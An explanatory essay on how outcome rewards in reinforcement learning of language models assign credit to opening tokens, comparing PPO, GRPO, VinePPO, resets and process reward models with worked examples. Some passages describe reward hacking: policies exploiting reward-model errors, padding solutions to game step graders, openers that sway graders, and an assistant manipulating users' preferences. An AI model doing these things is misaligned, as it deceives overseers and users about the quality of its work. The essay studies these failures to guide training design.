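# How Sequence-Level Rewards Shape What Early Tokens Are Optimized to Do

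## How a reward for the whole response reaches its first token

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a marker that ends the response. In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, a grader scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For a language model, the training procedure does this by changing the policy, the rule that gives each next token its probability.

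In the most common form of training with sequence-level rewards, a response receives one score, called an outcome reward, after its last token. The opening sentence gets no separate score, so training changes it using a score that also depends on everything after it. Such training may therefore favor openers (the first words or sentence of a response) for effects beyond what they say, such as framing the rest persuasively, committing the response to an answer, or hedging in advance. Determining whether it does requires first understanding how the final score changes the probability of the first token.

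### Learning from text and learning from scores

Before any reinforcement learning, developers train a language model to predict text. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set the two kinds of objective side by side. In pretraining, and in the supervised fine-tuning on example responses that follows it, the aim is to maximize the average of

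log π(next token | prefix)

over a body of existing text, where π is the policy and the prefix is everything before the token in question. Suppose one of those texts begins "Many people get this wrong." The loss at "Many" depends on the probability that the model gave to "Many" at that point and on nothing else. The model writes no continuation during this training, so there is no continuation for which "Many" could earn credit. The human author may well have picked that opening for its effect on readers, and a model that imitates human text picks up the habit along with the words. The loss itself, though, measures only the match with the text.

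The standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example responses written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a complete response and returns a single score. The difference between two responses' scores represents the log odds that a person would prefer the first to the second. In the last step, the policy (the language model being trained) writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends.

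Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. It also brought much longer responses. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts a typical RLHF response at about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averages around 23,000 tokens on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. In Chan and colleagues' notation, the reward is zero at every token except the last, so a single result, right or wrong, is used to train all of the roughly 23,000 token choices.

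### The policy gradient with one terminal reward

Write x for the prompt, y for the response, R(x, y) for its reward and θ for the weights of the network. Training tries to raise the expected reward

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) R(x, y)

and for that it needs the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises J fastest. The sum runs over every possible response, which is hopeless to compute. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard way out. By a rule of calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π, and this turns the gradient into an average over responses that the policy itself writes:

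∇J = E[ R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x) ]

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

∇J = E[ R(x, y) Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t | prefix) ]

The REINFORCE rule, which dates from 1992, raises the log-probability of each token in a sampled response in proportion to the response's score, so the first token gets the same weight as the last.

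That looks unfair to the tokens that mattered and too kind to those that didn't, and for any single response it is. On average it is neither. For a fixed prefix, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so the average of ∇log π over those tokens is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. Subtracting from R any number b that does not depend on the token drawn therefore leaves the expected gradient as it was. Such a number is a baseline. Now hold the prefix and the next token fixed and average over everything the policy might write afterwards. The reward averages out to Q(prefix, y_t), the expected reward once that token is in place. Take as the baseline V(prefix), the expected reward just before the token was drawn, and what remains is the token's advantage:

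A(prefix, y_t) = Q(prefix, y_t) − V(prefix)

Giving every token the same R − b thus yields, in expectation, the same gradient as giving each token its own advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), who trained simulated robots to walk, list the total reward, the reward minus a baseline and the advantage as interchangeable weights in the formula in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove a somewhat stronger result for language models in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. Even if each token had its own true reward that nobody could measure, a score for the whole response equal to the sum of those rewards would be enough for an unbiased gradient.

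In text generation, appending a token is deterministic and earns no immediate reward, so Q(prefix, y_t) equals V of the longer prefix, and the advantage is the amount by which the token changed the expected reward. When the advantages are summed over a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving R − V(x), the response's reward minus the reward expected from the prompt alone. A filler word that leaves the expected reward unchanged has an advantage of zero. An opener has a large advantage only if it changes the expected reward, which depends on what the model tends to write next. A scheme that credited each token only with its own reward would miss this effect on later tokens. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) writes out the missing terms, which are the products of each token's gradient with the rewards that arrive later.

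All of this holds on average, but any one batch of responses is noisy. Schulman and colleagues point out that the noise grows with sequence length, because the effect of one action mixes with the effects of all the others. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call the uniform weighting a credit assignment failure, because when one good step in the middle makes a response succeed, every token is reinforced equally, "including irrelevant preamble and filler". This is compatible with the title of He and colleagues' paper, because their result concerns the average over infinitely many responses, while Mishra and colleagues describe a single sampled one. Real training lies in between, so a stock phrase in a winning response does become more likely at that step, and it becomes less likely again only if it appears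 often enough in losing responses later.

### Where PPO and GRPO get their per-token numbers

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, attacks the noise by training a second network, the value function or critic, to estimate V for every prefix. The rewards it works with have two parts. The last token receives the score from the reward model, and every token pays a small penalty if the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, the reference model being the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. To turn these into advantages, PPO uses a method from Schulman and colleagues' paper. For each token it computes

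δ_t = reward at t + V(prefix with y_t) − V(prefix)

and then adds up δ_t, λ δ_{t+1}, λ² δ_{t+2} and so on, with λ between 0 and 1 (leaving out a further discount factor, which in text generation is usually 1 or close to it). At λ = 1 the sum is the reward that actually followed minus the critic's estimate, which gives an unbiased gradient however poor the critic is, but a noisy one. At λ = 0 only the change in the critic's estimate across that one token counts. This is much quieter, and it is wrong wherever the critic is wrong.

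For openers the setting matters more than one might think. Take λ = 0.95 and a response of 500 tokens. Whatever surprise the final score brings at the last token reaches the first token multiplied by 0.95 to the power 499, which is less than one part in a hundred billion. What the opener receives is, for practical purposes, the critic's estimate of how promising it is, together with the changes in that estimate over the next few dozen tokens. Outcomes reach it by a detour, through the training of the critic. If the critic overrates confident beginnings, the policy will learn confident beginnings for as long as the error lasts. (In InstructGPT the critic started out as a copy of the reward model.)

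Critics for language models tend to be poor. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*. From a half-written response, the critic has to work out both what would earn a high reward and what the policy will write, and its only training signal is one final score per response. They address this by showing the critic other responses to the same prompt, along with their scores. More commonly, developers train without a critic.

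Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the best-known method of that kind. For each prompt it samples a group of responses, scores them all, and gives response i the number

A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in response i then gets the same advantage, A_i. The group mean includes the response's own score, so it is not strictly a valid baseline, but *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that the result differs from that of a leave-one-out baseline only by a constant factor, which the learning rate absorbs. Both PPO and GRPO also clip the update, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set proportion from its value when the batch was sampled. Clipping introduces some bias, and according to Shen and colleagues, dividing by the standard deviation introduces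 more. The exact equality between a shared reward and individual advantages therefore holds for REINFORCE, and the algorithms in use approximate it.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same weight, but sampled responses to the same prompt often begin with the same words and then diverge. If eight responses in a group of sixteen share their first sentence, their eight weights add up on that sentence, and the good and bad luck of the individual responses partly cancels out. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) formalizes this by showing that a shared prefix gets, in effect, the mean reward of the responses that begin with it. Late tokens that occur in only one response get no such averaging. Mishra and colleagues' complaint about preamble therefore applies most to openers that appear only once in a group and least to the common ones.

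Their paper also points out that when all responses to a prompt score the same, every A_i is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. So an opener can gain or lose probability only on prompts where some responses succeed and others fail.

### What the penalty does to a single token

The penalty for departing from the reference model is there because a policy that maximizes a learned score alone will find and exploit the reward model's mistakes, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, explains. With it, the quantity to maximize becomes

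E[r] − β KL(π, π_ref)

Here r is the reward, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Chan and colleagues note that the penalty only restrains the policy and carries no information about how to get a better score. But it does give the problem a unique closed-form solution, in which the probability of each complete response is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

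To get from whole responses to one token, add up these probabilities over every response that starts with a given prefix and token, and divide by the total over every response that starts with the prefix. The result is

π*(y_t | prefix) = π_ref(y_t | prefix) × E_ref[exp(r/β) | prefix, y_t] / E_ref[exp(r/β) | prefix]

where E_ref is an average over the ways in which the reference model would finish the response. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) gives the optimum in the same shape, with exp(Q/β) as the multiplying factor. A token gains probability if the reference model's continuations do better after it than they do from the prefix in general. How "better" counts depends on β. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the two ends of the range: with a large β the formula goes by the average reward of the continuations, and as β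 shrinks it goes more and more by the best reward among them.

### A plain opener and a set-up opener

In an invented example, a grader gives approved responses a reward of 1 and all others a reward of 0. On a certain question, the reference model begins with a plain opener, which states the answer, with probability 0.8, and the grader approves half of those responses. With probability 0.2 it begins with a set-up opener, which prepares the reader for the argument, and the grader approves 70 percent of those. The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54, so the plain opener has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.54 = −0.04 and the set-up opener has an advantage of 0.7 − 0.54 = +0.16.

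The training procedure does not observe these advantages directly, only approvals. With 0.54 as the baseline, a plain opener gets a weight of +0.46 when the grader approves and −0.54 when it does not. These weights average −0.04, which is the plain opener's advantage, but each one is more than ten times as large as that average. It takes about 156 responses with the plain opener to bring the standard error of their mean weight down to 0.04. The set-up opener has a larger advantage, 0.16, and about eight responses bring the standard error down to that size. In small groups, the update can easily point the wrong way. Suppose GRPO samples five responses, four with the plain opener, of which two are approved, and one with the set-up opener, which fails, as 30 percent of set-up responses do. The group mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.49, and the better opener receives a weight of −0.82.

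Averaged over enough batches, the set-up opener gains probability, but only a little by the time training reaches the penalized optimum. With β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is e² ≈ 7.39 for an approved response and 1 for any other. The average factor is then 4.19 after the plain opener and 5.47 after the set-up opener, so the formula gives the set-up opener a probability of 0.246, up from 0.2. Lowering the penalty can't raise that probability above 0.14/0.54, or about 0.259.

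The ceiling exists because training also changes the later tokens. As β goes to zero, the optimal policy becomes the reference model restricted to its approved responses, of which 0.14/0.54, or about 26 percent, begin with the set-up opener. Every response is then approved, whichever opener it has, so the choice of opener no longer affects the reward. Much of this has already happened at β = 0.5, where approval is 88 percent after the plain opener and 95 percent after the set-up opener, and the overall rate has risen from 54 to 90 percent. If only the choice of opener had changed, the overall rate would have reached just 54.9 percent.

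If the continuations are instead frozen, so that the model continues each opener just as the reference model would, approval can rise only through the choice of opener. The odds of the set-up opener then grow by a factor of exp(0.2/β). The table gives this opener's probability at the optimum with and without frozen continuations.

| β | Later tokens learn as well | Later tokens stay frozen |
|---|---|---|
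| 1 | 0.229 | 0.234 |
| 0.5 | 0.246 | 0.272 |
| 0.1 | 0.259 | 0.649 |
| approaching 0 | 0.259 | 1 |

If continuations are frozen and there is no penalty, the set-up opener ends up with all the probability, whether its advantage is one percentage point or twenty. Some methods do value tokens using frozen continuations. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) steers a model during generation without changing its weights. It rates each candidate token by how the unmodified model would continue from it, with a penalty for drifting away from that model. The paper describes its formulation as more restrictive than reinforcement learning on whole sequences.

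When training has no penalty and the later tokens can also learn, any mixture of openers is optimal once approval is certain after each of them, so the final mixture depends on the path training takes. Suppose that after the plain opener a single later token decides whether the grader approves. At the start of training, the gradient on the log-odds of that later choice is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. The gradient on the log-odds of the opener is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.032, about a sixth as large. The later token therefore learns faster, which closes the gap between the two openers' approval rates, and the opener's probability stops changing at whatever value it has reached by then.

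So the pressure on openers is strongest where the later tokens cannot secure approval by themselves. If the plain opener leads to approval only 5 percent of the time instead of 50, and everything else stays the same, the ceiling for the set-up opener rises from 0.259 to 0.78, even with the penalty in place. Later tokens may have little effect on approval when a problem is so hard that only certain beginnings lead the model to a solution, or when a grader settles on a verdict after the first sentence.

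### Four ways to reinforce an opener

The +0.16 advantage of responses with the set-up opener could arise in several ways. In a direct effect, the grader rewards the opener itself, as when a person gives a higher mark to a response that starts politely. In a framing effect, the opener changes how the grader reads the rest, so that the same argument looks sounder after a confident introduction. In a steering effect, the opener changes what the model writes next, and the new text earns the reward. In incidental reinforcement, the opener doesn't affect the score but happens to appear in responses that scored well, so the noise of a finite batch raises its probability.

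Experiments can tell these apart by intervening on the response. In one test the experimenter swaps the opener and keeps the body word for word. Any change in the score then comes from the grader, so it is direct or framing. In the other, the experimenter forces the opener and lets the model continue, which brings in steering as well. Write f(o, b) for the score of opener o followed by body b, and B_plain and B_set-up for the bodies that the model writes after each opener. The full gap between the openers splits into two parts:

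E f(set-up, B_set-up) − E f(plain, B_plain) =
[E f(set-up, B_plain) − E f(plain, B_plain)] + [E f(set-up, B_set-up) − E f(set-up, B_plain)]

The bracket with B_plain in both terms is the swap test, and the other bracket is steering. If pasting the set-up opener onto plain bodies raises their approval rate from 0.5 to 0.55, the grader's response to the opener itself accounts for 0.05 of the 0.2 gap and steering accounts for 0.15. The split could differ if the swap used bodies from B_set-up instead, and a set-up opener may read oddly before a body that never takes up what it prepared. Running the swap both ways shows how much the choice of bodies matters.

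Separating direct effects from framing effects requires a finer version of the swap. A human grader or a judging language model can rate only the body, once under each opener, for instance by marking whether a particular step is correct. If the verdict on the unchanged step changes, the opener is framing it. A reward model returns only one number, so the experimenter has to attach the opener to many bodies, strong and weak. A bonus that is the same for every body suggests a direct effect, and one that depends on the body suggests framing, though the line between the two is blurry.

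Zhang sets out conditions under which comparisons of this kind identify a cause. The experimenter has to restore the same state before the point of intervention and run both branches under the same continuation policy, grader and sources of randomness. The mean difference between paired branches is then an unbiased estimate of the effect. Changing the continuation policy, or the alternative that the opener is compared with, changes which effect is being estimated. Zhang also recommends repeating nominally identical branches to measure how much the results vary without any intended change. Comparing responses that happened to open differently is reasonably safe if they all answer the same prompt, because the sampling program has in effect assigned the openers at random. The comparison is unreliable across different prompts, because the model may use set-up openers mainly on easy questions.

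When reinforcement is incidental, an opener becomes more common in training even though neither the swap nor the forced opener improves the score. Incidental reinforcement comes from noise, so a second training run with a different random seed should favour different openers, whereas an opener with a real advantage should tend to become more common in both runs.

The type of grader limits which effects are possible. In RLVR with an automatic checker that reads only the final answer, the opener can't affect the score directly, so it can be reinforced only through steering or chance. A person or a reward model reads the whole response, including the opener, so all four effects can operate at once.

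## Mathematics training: credit by outcome, by step and by token

In mathematics, an automatic checker can score a solution by its final answer alone, so the opening tokens gain credit only by steering later tokens toward a correct answer or by chance. Researchers have also compared more ways of assigning credit in mathematics than in any other field: one score for the whole solution, one for each step, or one for each token.

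Replacing a single score for the whole solution with a score for each step can serve two different purposes, which the literature often conflates. A method may keep the final answer as the goal and estimate more accurately how much each step contributed to it. An opening step that sets up a later success still earns credit for that, perhaps more reliably than before. Or a method may change the goal and credit a step for being good in itself, regardless of the final answer. Both kinds of method score every step, so step scores alone do not show which incentive a method creates.

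### Fresh rollouts and resets

A language model can write a new ending to a solution from any point in it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses this to replace PPO's critic. It splits each training solution into steps. At the start of every step, the policy writes K fresh endings (nine by default), and the share that reach the right answer is the estimate of V, the expected reward at that point. A step's credit is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, with the actual reward replacing the estimate after the last step. Every token in a step gets that step's credit, and PPO then runs as usual. The policy does not train on the fresh endings.

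Take an invented problem: two numbers add up to 20 and differ by 6, so what is their product? The policy solves it 40 percent of the time. One training solution has three steps:

1. "Call the numbers 10 + d and 10 − d." From here the policy succeeds 70 percent of the time.
2. "They differ by 6, so d = 6." This is a slip, because the difference is 2d, and the success rate falls to 20 percent.
3. "But 16 and 4 differ by 12, so d is 3 and the product is 13 × 7 = 91." The answer is right and the reward is 1.

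| Step | One outcome credit for all | VinePPO credit from the true rates | VinePPO credit if 4, 6 and 2 of nine endings succeed | Is the step valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set-up | +0.60 | 0.70 − 0.40 = +0.30 | +0.22 | 1 |
| 2. Slip | +0.60 | 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50 | −0.44 | 0 |
| 3. Correction | +0.60 | 1 − 0.20 = +0.80 | +0.78 | 1 |

When all steps share the outcome's credit, the slip gains as much as the correction. Averaged over many solutions, the set-up step earns +0.30 under either method, but the credit from a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.46, compared with about 0.22 for VinePPO's estimate, which requires 27 extra endings for one training solution. The calculation doesn't measure whether the first step is true or clear, so a false or irrelevant sentence that raised the success rate from 40 to 70 percent would also earn +0.30.

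Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO with both models on both datasets. Each training iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and twice as long for the large one. But VinePPO needed enough fewer iterations to match PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the small model and two thirds for the large one. The comparison isolates the precision of the credit estimates unusually well because the PPO runs used λ = 1. At that setting, a bad critic adds noise without biasing the gradient, so (clipping aside) both methods estimated the same credit, and VinePPO did so more precisely.

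For most of the training, PPO's critic did little better than chance at picking the most promising of five possible next steps sampled from the same point, even though it explained 70 to 90 percent of the variance in rewards, which counts as well trained. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, while VinePPO's shrank, probably because fewer continuations are possible later on. Fresh rollouts are therefore noisiest at the opener, where K has to be larger to give the same precision.

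Resets use the same ability to restart, but train on the new endings. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) have the policy write four complete solutions to a problem. They then take a failed solution, ask the policy to identify the first wrong step, and have it write four new endings from just before that step. An outcome check scores each ending against the other three, and the policy is trained only on the new text. In their idealized analysis, an oracle finds the points that leave room for improvement. If a fraction p of all points do, resetting at those points takes p² times as many samples as resetting at random. When one point in ten qualifies, that is a hundredth as many.

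Unlike an oracle, real policies are poor at locating errors. On coding problems, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, about half of the error locations they picked were at or before the true point of failure. New endings from those error-free beginnings succeeded in 28.7 percent of cases, against 16.3 percent from the others, counting a case as a success if any of four endings worked. The method had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks with one model and six of ten with another, while random resets did about as well as GRPO. Better credit assignment is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, though, because the gains came on subjects other than the one used in training. On Olympiad problems, the kind used in training, the larger model scored 26.0 percent before training, 25.0 after GRPO and 25.5 after training with resets.

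Resets may well put less pressure on openers than VinePPO does, but this is a conjecture that Samanta and colleagues did not test. The shared beginning receives no gradient from the new endings, so the opener learns only from the four complete solutions, unless the policy puts the error in the first step. The later steps also get extra training, and later tokens that learn quickly shrink the gap between openers, as in the example of the plain and set-up openers.

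### Why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

There is a general way to add rewards for single tokens without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved the result in 1999, and Chan and colleagues rely on it for language models. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to every prefix. Each time the policy adds a token, pay it an extra

F = γ Φ(prefix with the token) − Φ(prefix)

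where γ is the discount factor. Take γ = 1 and give every finished response a potential of zero. When the extras are added up over a response, the intermediate potentials cancel and leave −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt. A constant cannot change which response is best. The same holds from any later point: the expected reward from there on drops by Φ(prefix), a number already settled before the next token, so all advantages stay as they were.

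Shaping does change when the reward arrives. If Φ is the success rate in the worked example, the extra rewards for the three steps are +0.30, −0.50 and −0.20. Adding the final reward of 1 to the last step gives +0.30, −0.50 and +0.80, which are VinePPO's credits. A training procedure that uses rewards from only the next few tokens would otherwise leave out the set-up step's effect on the answer, but this potential rewards that effect immediately. Shaping therefore keeps the incentive to set up later success and can make that behavior easier to learn. A bonus of 0.1 for every valid step is not potential-based. Five trivial but valid extra steps would add 0.5 to the total, so the best policy under that bonus might pad its solutions.

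Chan and colleagues apply the theorem to their own method, which gives each token a share of the final score in proportion to its attention weight in the reward model. These weights set how heavily the reward model draws on each token when it computes the score. The method adds almost no computation, and in their experiments it made training faster and more stable. Their potential is the final score multiplied by the attention accumulated so far. It therefore depends on text that the policy has not yet written, but the theorem requires a function of the prefix alone.

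The best policy stays the same for a simpler reason, because the shares add up to the score (or to a fixed multiple of it, if the original reward stays in full). Credit for late tokens is less reliable. A late token helps determine the shares of earlier tokens but gets no credit for them because they come before it. The first token's own share and all later shares make up the whole score, so it is still rewarded for setting up what follows. With λ below 1, it receives its own share in full, but its credit for later shares depends on the critic's estimates, so a reward model that attends heavily to openings could make them matter more in practice.

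Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, offer a more principled way to divide credit. The method treats each segment of a finished response as a player, adds the segments in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the score when it joins. If an opener alone scores 0.1, the body alone 0.5 and both together 0.8, the opener adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.3 when it joins the body, so its Shapley value is 0.2 and the body's is 0.6. Shuyuan Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, presents SCAR, a method of this kind, as a way to turn a reward model's single score into a signal for every part of a response. With n segments there are 2ⁿ combinations to score, so SCAR scores only a sample.

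The body keeps its wording when the opener is removed, so the opener's own Shapley value captures its direct and framing effects. If the opener led the model to write a better body, that improvement appears in the body's share. Training still rewards this steering when it passes later rewards back to earlier tokens, as PPO does, because the opener then receives the body's share as well.

Other variants delete or rearrange reasoning steps. SPRO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey of credit assignment, removes a step and measures how much the chance of a correct answer falls. Its reported training efficiency is 3.4 times that of GRPO. *SSVPO*, presented at ICLR 2026, inserts steps into alternative chains and drops those that receive no credit. It reports accuracy gains of up to 11.6 percent, up to 18.1 percent fewer tokens, and better results than GRPO and VinePPO on seven benchmarks. Such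 trimming would remove much of the preamble that shared outcome credit reinforces by accident.

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that splitting human preferences into token rewards can amplify noise, because the preferences are noisy and concern whole responses. They add that attention weights may not track what caused a score, and that Shapley values inherit the reward model's errors. Their method divides the score first among sentences, then among tokens. The objection is stronger for chat models than for mathematics, where the final check is nearly free of noise.

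### Judging a step on its own merits

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome feedback, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter language model. They trained two graders, both of which produced a score after every step. The outcome-supervised grader learned to predict whether the solution would end in the right answer. The process-supervised grader learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct, using 1,560 solutions in which human annotators had marked the first major mistake.

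The researchers trained the policies by expert iteration, which means sampling many candidates, keeping the best and fine-tuning the policy on it. With the outcome grader, they sampled 96 complete solutions and kept the one with the highest score. With the process grader, they sampled 96 candidates for the first step, kept the best, and repeated this for each later step. Each step was its own episode, so the first step was selected on its own score, regardless of what followed.

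The table gives percentages for policies that all started from a model fine-tuned on human solutions. Reasoning errors are the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step.

| Further training | Wrong answers, single attempt | Wrong answers, 96 attempts weighted by a grader | Reasoning errors, 96 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| On correct final answers | 35.0 | 14.2 | 3.7 |
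| On the outcome grader's scores | 31.2 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| On the process grader's scores | 34.4 | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Judging steps separately did not visibly improve the soundness of the reasoning. The figures of 3.4 and 3.8 are each based on 200 problems, and they range from 0 to 6.8 and from 0.5 to 7.1 depending on whether one rater or both had to object. In single attempts, with no grader helping to choose the answer, training on the outcome grader's scores did better by about three points. This is some evidence that a step's later consequences provide useful information, though the two procedures also differed in what they sampled.

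The two graders were similar. The outcome grader's predictions matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can recognize a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

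Rewarding correct final answers does not always produce correct reasoning. One policy, which learned from correct final answers without human solutions, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right answer. With majority voting in place of a grader, 19.8 percent of that policy's correct answers contained a reasoning error, against 11.4 percent for the model fine-tuned on human solutions. But the two had different starting points. Training the fine-tuned model itself on final answers moved its rate from 11.4 to 12.1 percent, which is within the noise. So rewarding only the answer left bad reasoning in place, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it created any.

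The paper's more important argument for process feedback concerns a danger that cannot be tested on GSM8K. An assistant that maximizes its users' total satisfaction may learn to push them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, and each action is trained only on its own rating, an early action gets no credit for influencing later ratings. It might still influence them, but training would no longer select for that. MONA, a later training method, rests on similar reasoning. Uesato and colleagues expect process and outcome feedback to diverge more outside mathematics, where manipulation can raise a rating, than in mathematics, where a faulty calculation seldom gives a correct answer.

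The annotators had the reference solution, and their instructions counted a step as a major mistake if it stated something false or had to be undone before the solution could succeed. The second condition made even these step-level labels depend partly on what the annotator expected to come later. An opening step trained on such labels can therefore earn credit for leading toward a solution, but not for an effect on later scores that the annotator did not foresee or would not approve of.

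*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to judging the step alone. Every step lists its supporting facts, the rule applied and the conclusion, and its label depends on whether it is valid given what precedes it. A valid step passes even if it does not help solve the problem. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) warns that a grader of correctness may overlook where an unfinished solution is heading. Uesato and colleagues saw a hint of this when final-answer errors rose by one to two percent after they used graders to choose after each step instead of among finished solutions.

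### Cheap labels and the return of the outcome

The oldest complaint against process rewards is that they need expensive human labels. PRM800K, a 2023 dataset, contains 800,000 human labels for individual steps. In the same project, process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision, and a process-supervised model solved 78 percent of a representative subset of MATH problems. But *MM-PRM* (2025) describes such labelling as costly, slow and hard to scale, particularly in mathematics, where annotators need expert knowledge. Uesato and colleagues report that a final-answer label takes one to four tokens per question, compared with hundreds for a written solution.

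The usual solution is to have a model label the steps. Math-Shepherd, an early method of this kind, samples several continuations from the end of a step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. Zhang describes a successor, OmegaPRM, that searches the possible continuations more efficiently. The OmegaPRM paper, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), defines a process reward model as one that predicts whether each step is correct.

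Labels from continuations instead measure the chance of success after the step, which is VinePPO's V. In the worked example, the set-up step would score 0.70 and the slip 0.20. If the policy chooses among several first steps and keeps the one with the highest label, it also keeps the one with the highest advantage, because all the candidates start from the same success rate of 0.40. This fully restores the incentive to set up later success, even though the method scores steps and treats each as its own episode.

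Such a label also depends on which model writes the continuations. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) includes a comparison method that samples eight continuations per prefix from one Qwen model and trains a grader on the results. The grader's scores reflect how well that Qwen model would do from a given prefix, and another policy might do better or worse. The paper's own method instead derives labels from the model's internal routing, meaning which parts of the network process which tokens.

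The training algorithm can also reintroduce the outcome by making a token's credit depend on later steps. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, tests a version that uses step scores. It normalizes all the step scores in a group, then gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards. Suppose the steps in a group have a mean score of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The example's validity scores of 1, 0 and 1 then normalize to +0.5, −2 and +0.5, so tokens in the three steps receive −1.0, −1.5 and +0.5. Training makes the set-up step less likely, even though it is valid, because the second step contains an error. An opener can therefore earn more credit by leading to steps that score well.

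Zhang's claim that process reward models are "fundamentally a credit assignment mechanism" needs qualification. It fits Math-Shepherd, whose scores divide up responsibility for an outcome. It does not fit scores for logical validity, since a solution can consist of valid steps and never reach an answer. PRL, another method in the survey, supports this distinction by deriving the ideal step reward from an outcome objective with a bonus for varied output. The resulting step reward is the advantage.

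### Gaming the step grader

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on the scores of process reward models can exploit systematic errors in those scores without reasoning any better. Adding up the scores makes this worse because it rewards a policy for adding safe steps. For example, a solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 totals 2.0. Adding three harmless restatements that score 0.9 each raises the total to 4.7 without fixing the bad step.

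PURE, a 2025 method in Zhang's survey, values a point in a solution by the lowest step score still to come instead of the sum. The padded solution is then worth 0.2, the same as without the padding. This blocks padding, but an opener still earns credit for its effect on later steps, here for helping the solution avoid steps that the grader would score low. DeepSeekMath suggests another remedy: repeatedly retraining the grader on the policy's latest solutions, with 10 percent of older data mixed in. That adds work, and the policy can exploit each new grader until the next one replaces it.

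Treating each step as its own episode limits how much a step can gain from gaming the grader. A step can still raise its own score with wording that the grader overrates. A process grader also reads the earlier steps along with the current one, so a confident first step might make it more lenient towards the third. The first step gets credit for that leniency only if training passes later scores back to it, which doesn't happen when each step is its own episode.

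The other option is to train without step scores. In 2025, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO and a check of the final answer. VinePPO and resets improve on that kind of training without a learned grader. The drawback is that intermediate text is supervised only through its effect on the answer.

Researchers have since tried many methods without settling on one. Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit in language model training between January 2024 and July 2026, 21 of them for reasoning, but does not rank them because the papers' setups differ too much. Of the 42 papers Zhang's survey covers in detail, 32 address the lack of a reliable way to check intermediate steps. Zhang also notes that restarting from a text prefix may not restore a model's exact internal state, which adds some noise to methods like VinePPO.

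The table sets out what each scheme pays an early token for.

| Scheme | What earns an early token credit | Does setting up later reward pay? |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome reward for all tokens (GRPO) | The final score relative to other responses | Yes, with much noise |
| Learned critic (PPO) | The final score relative to the critic's forecast; with λ well below 1, mostly changes in that forecast | Yes, as far as the critic recognizes it |
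| Fresh rollouts (VinePPO) | The measured change in the success rate across its step | Yes, with less noise |
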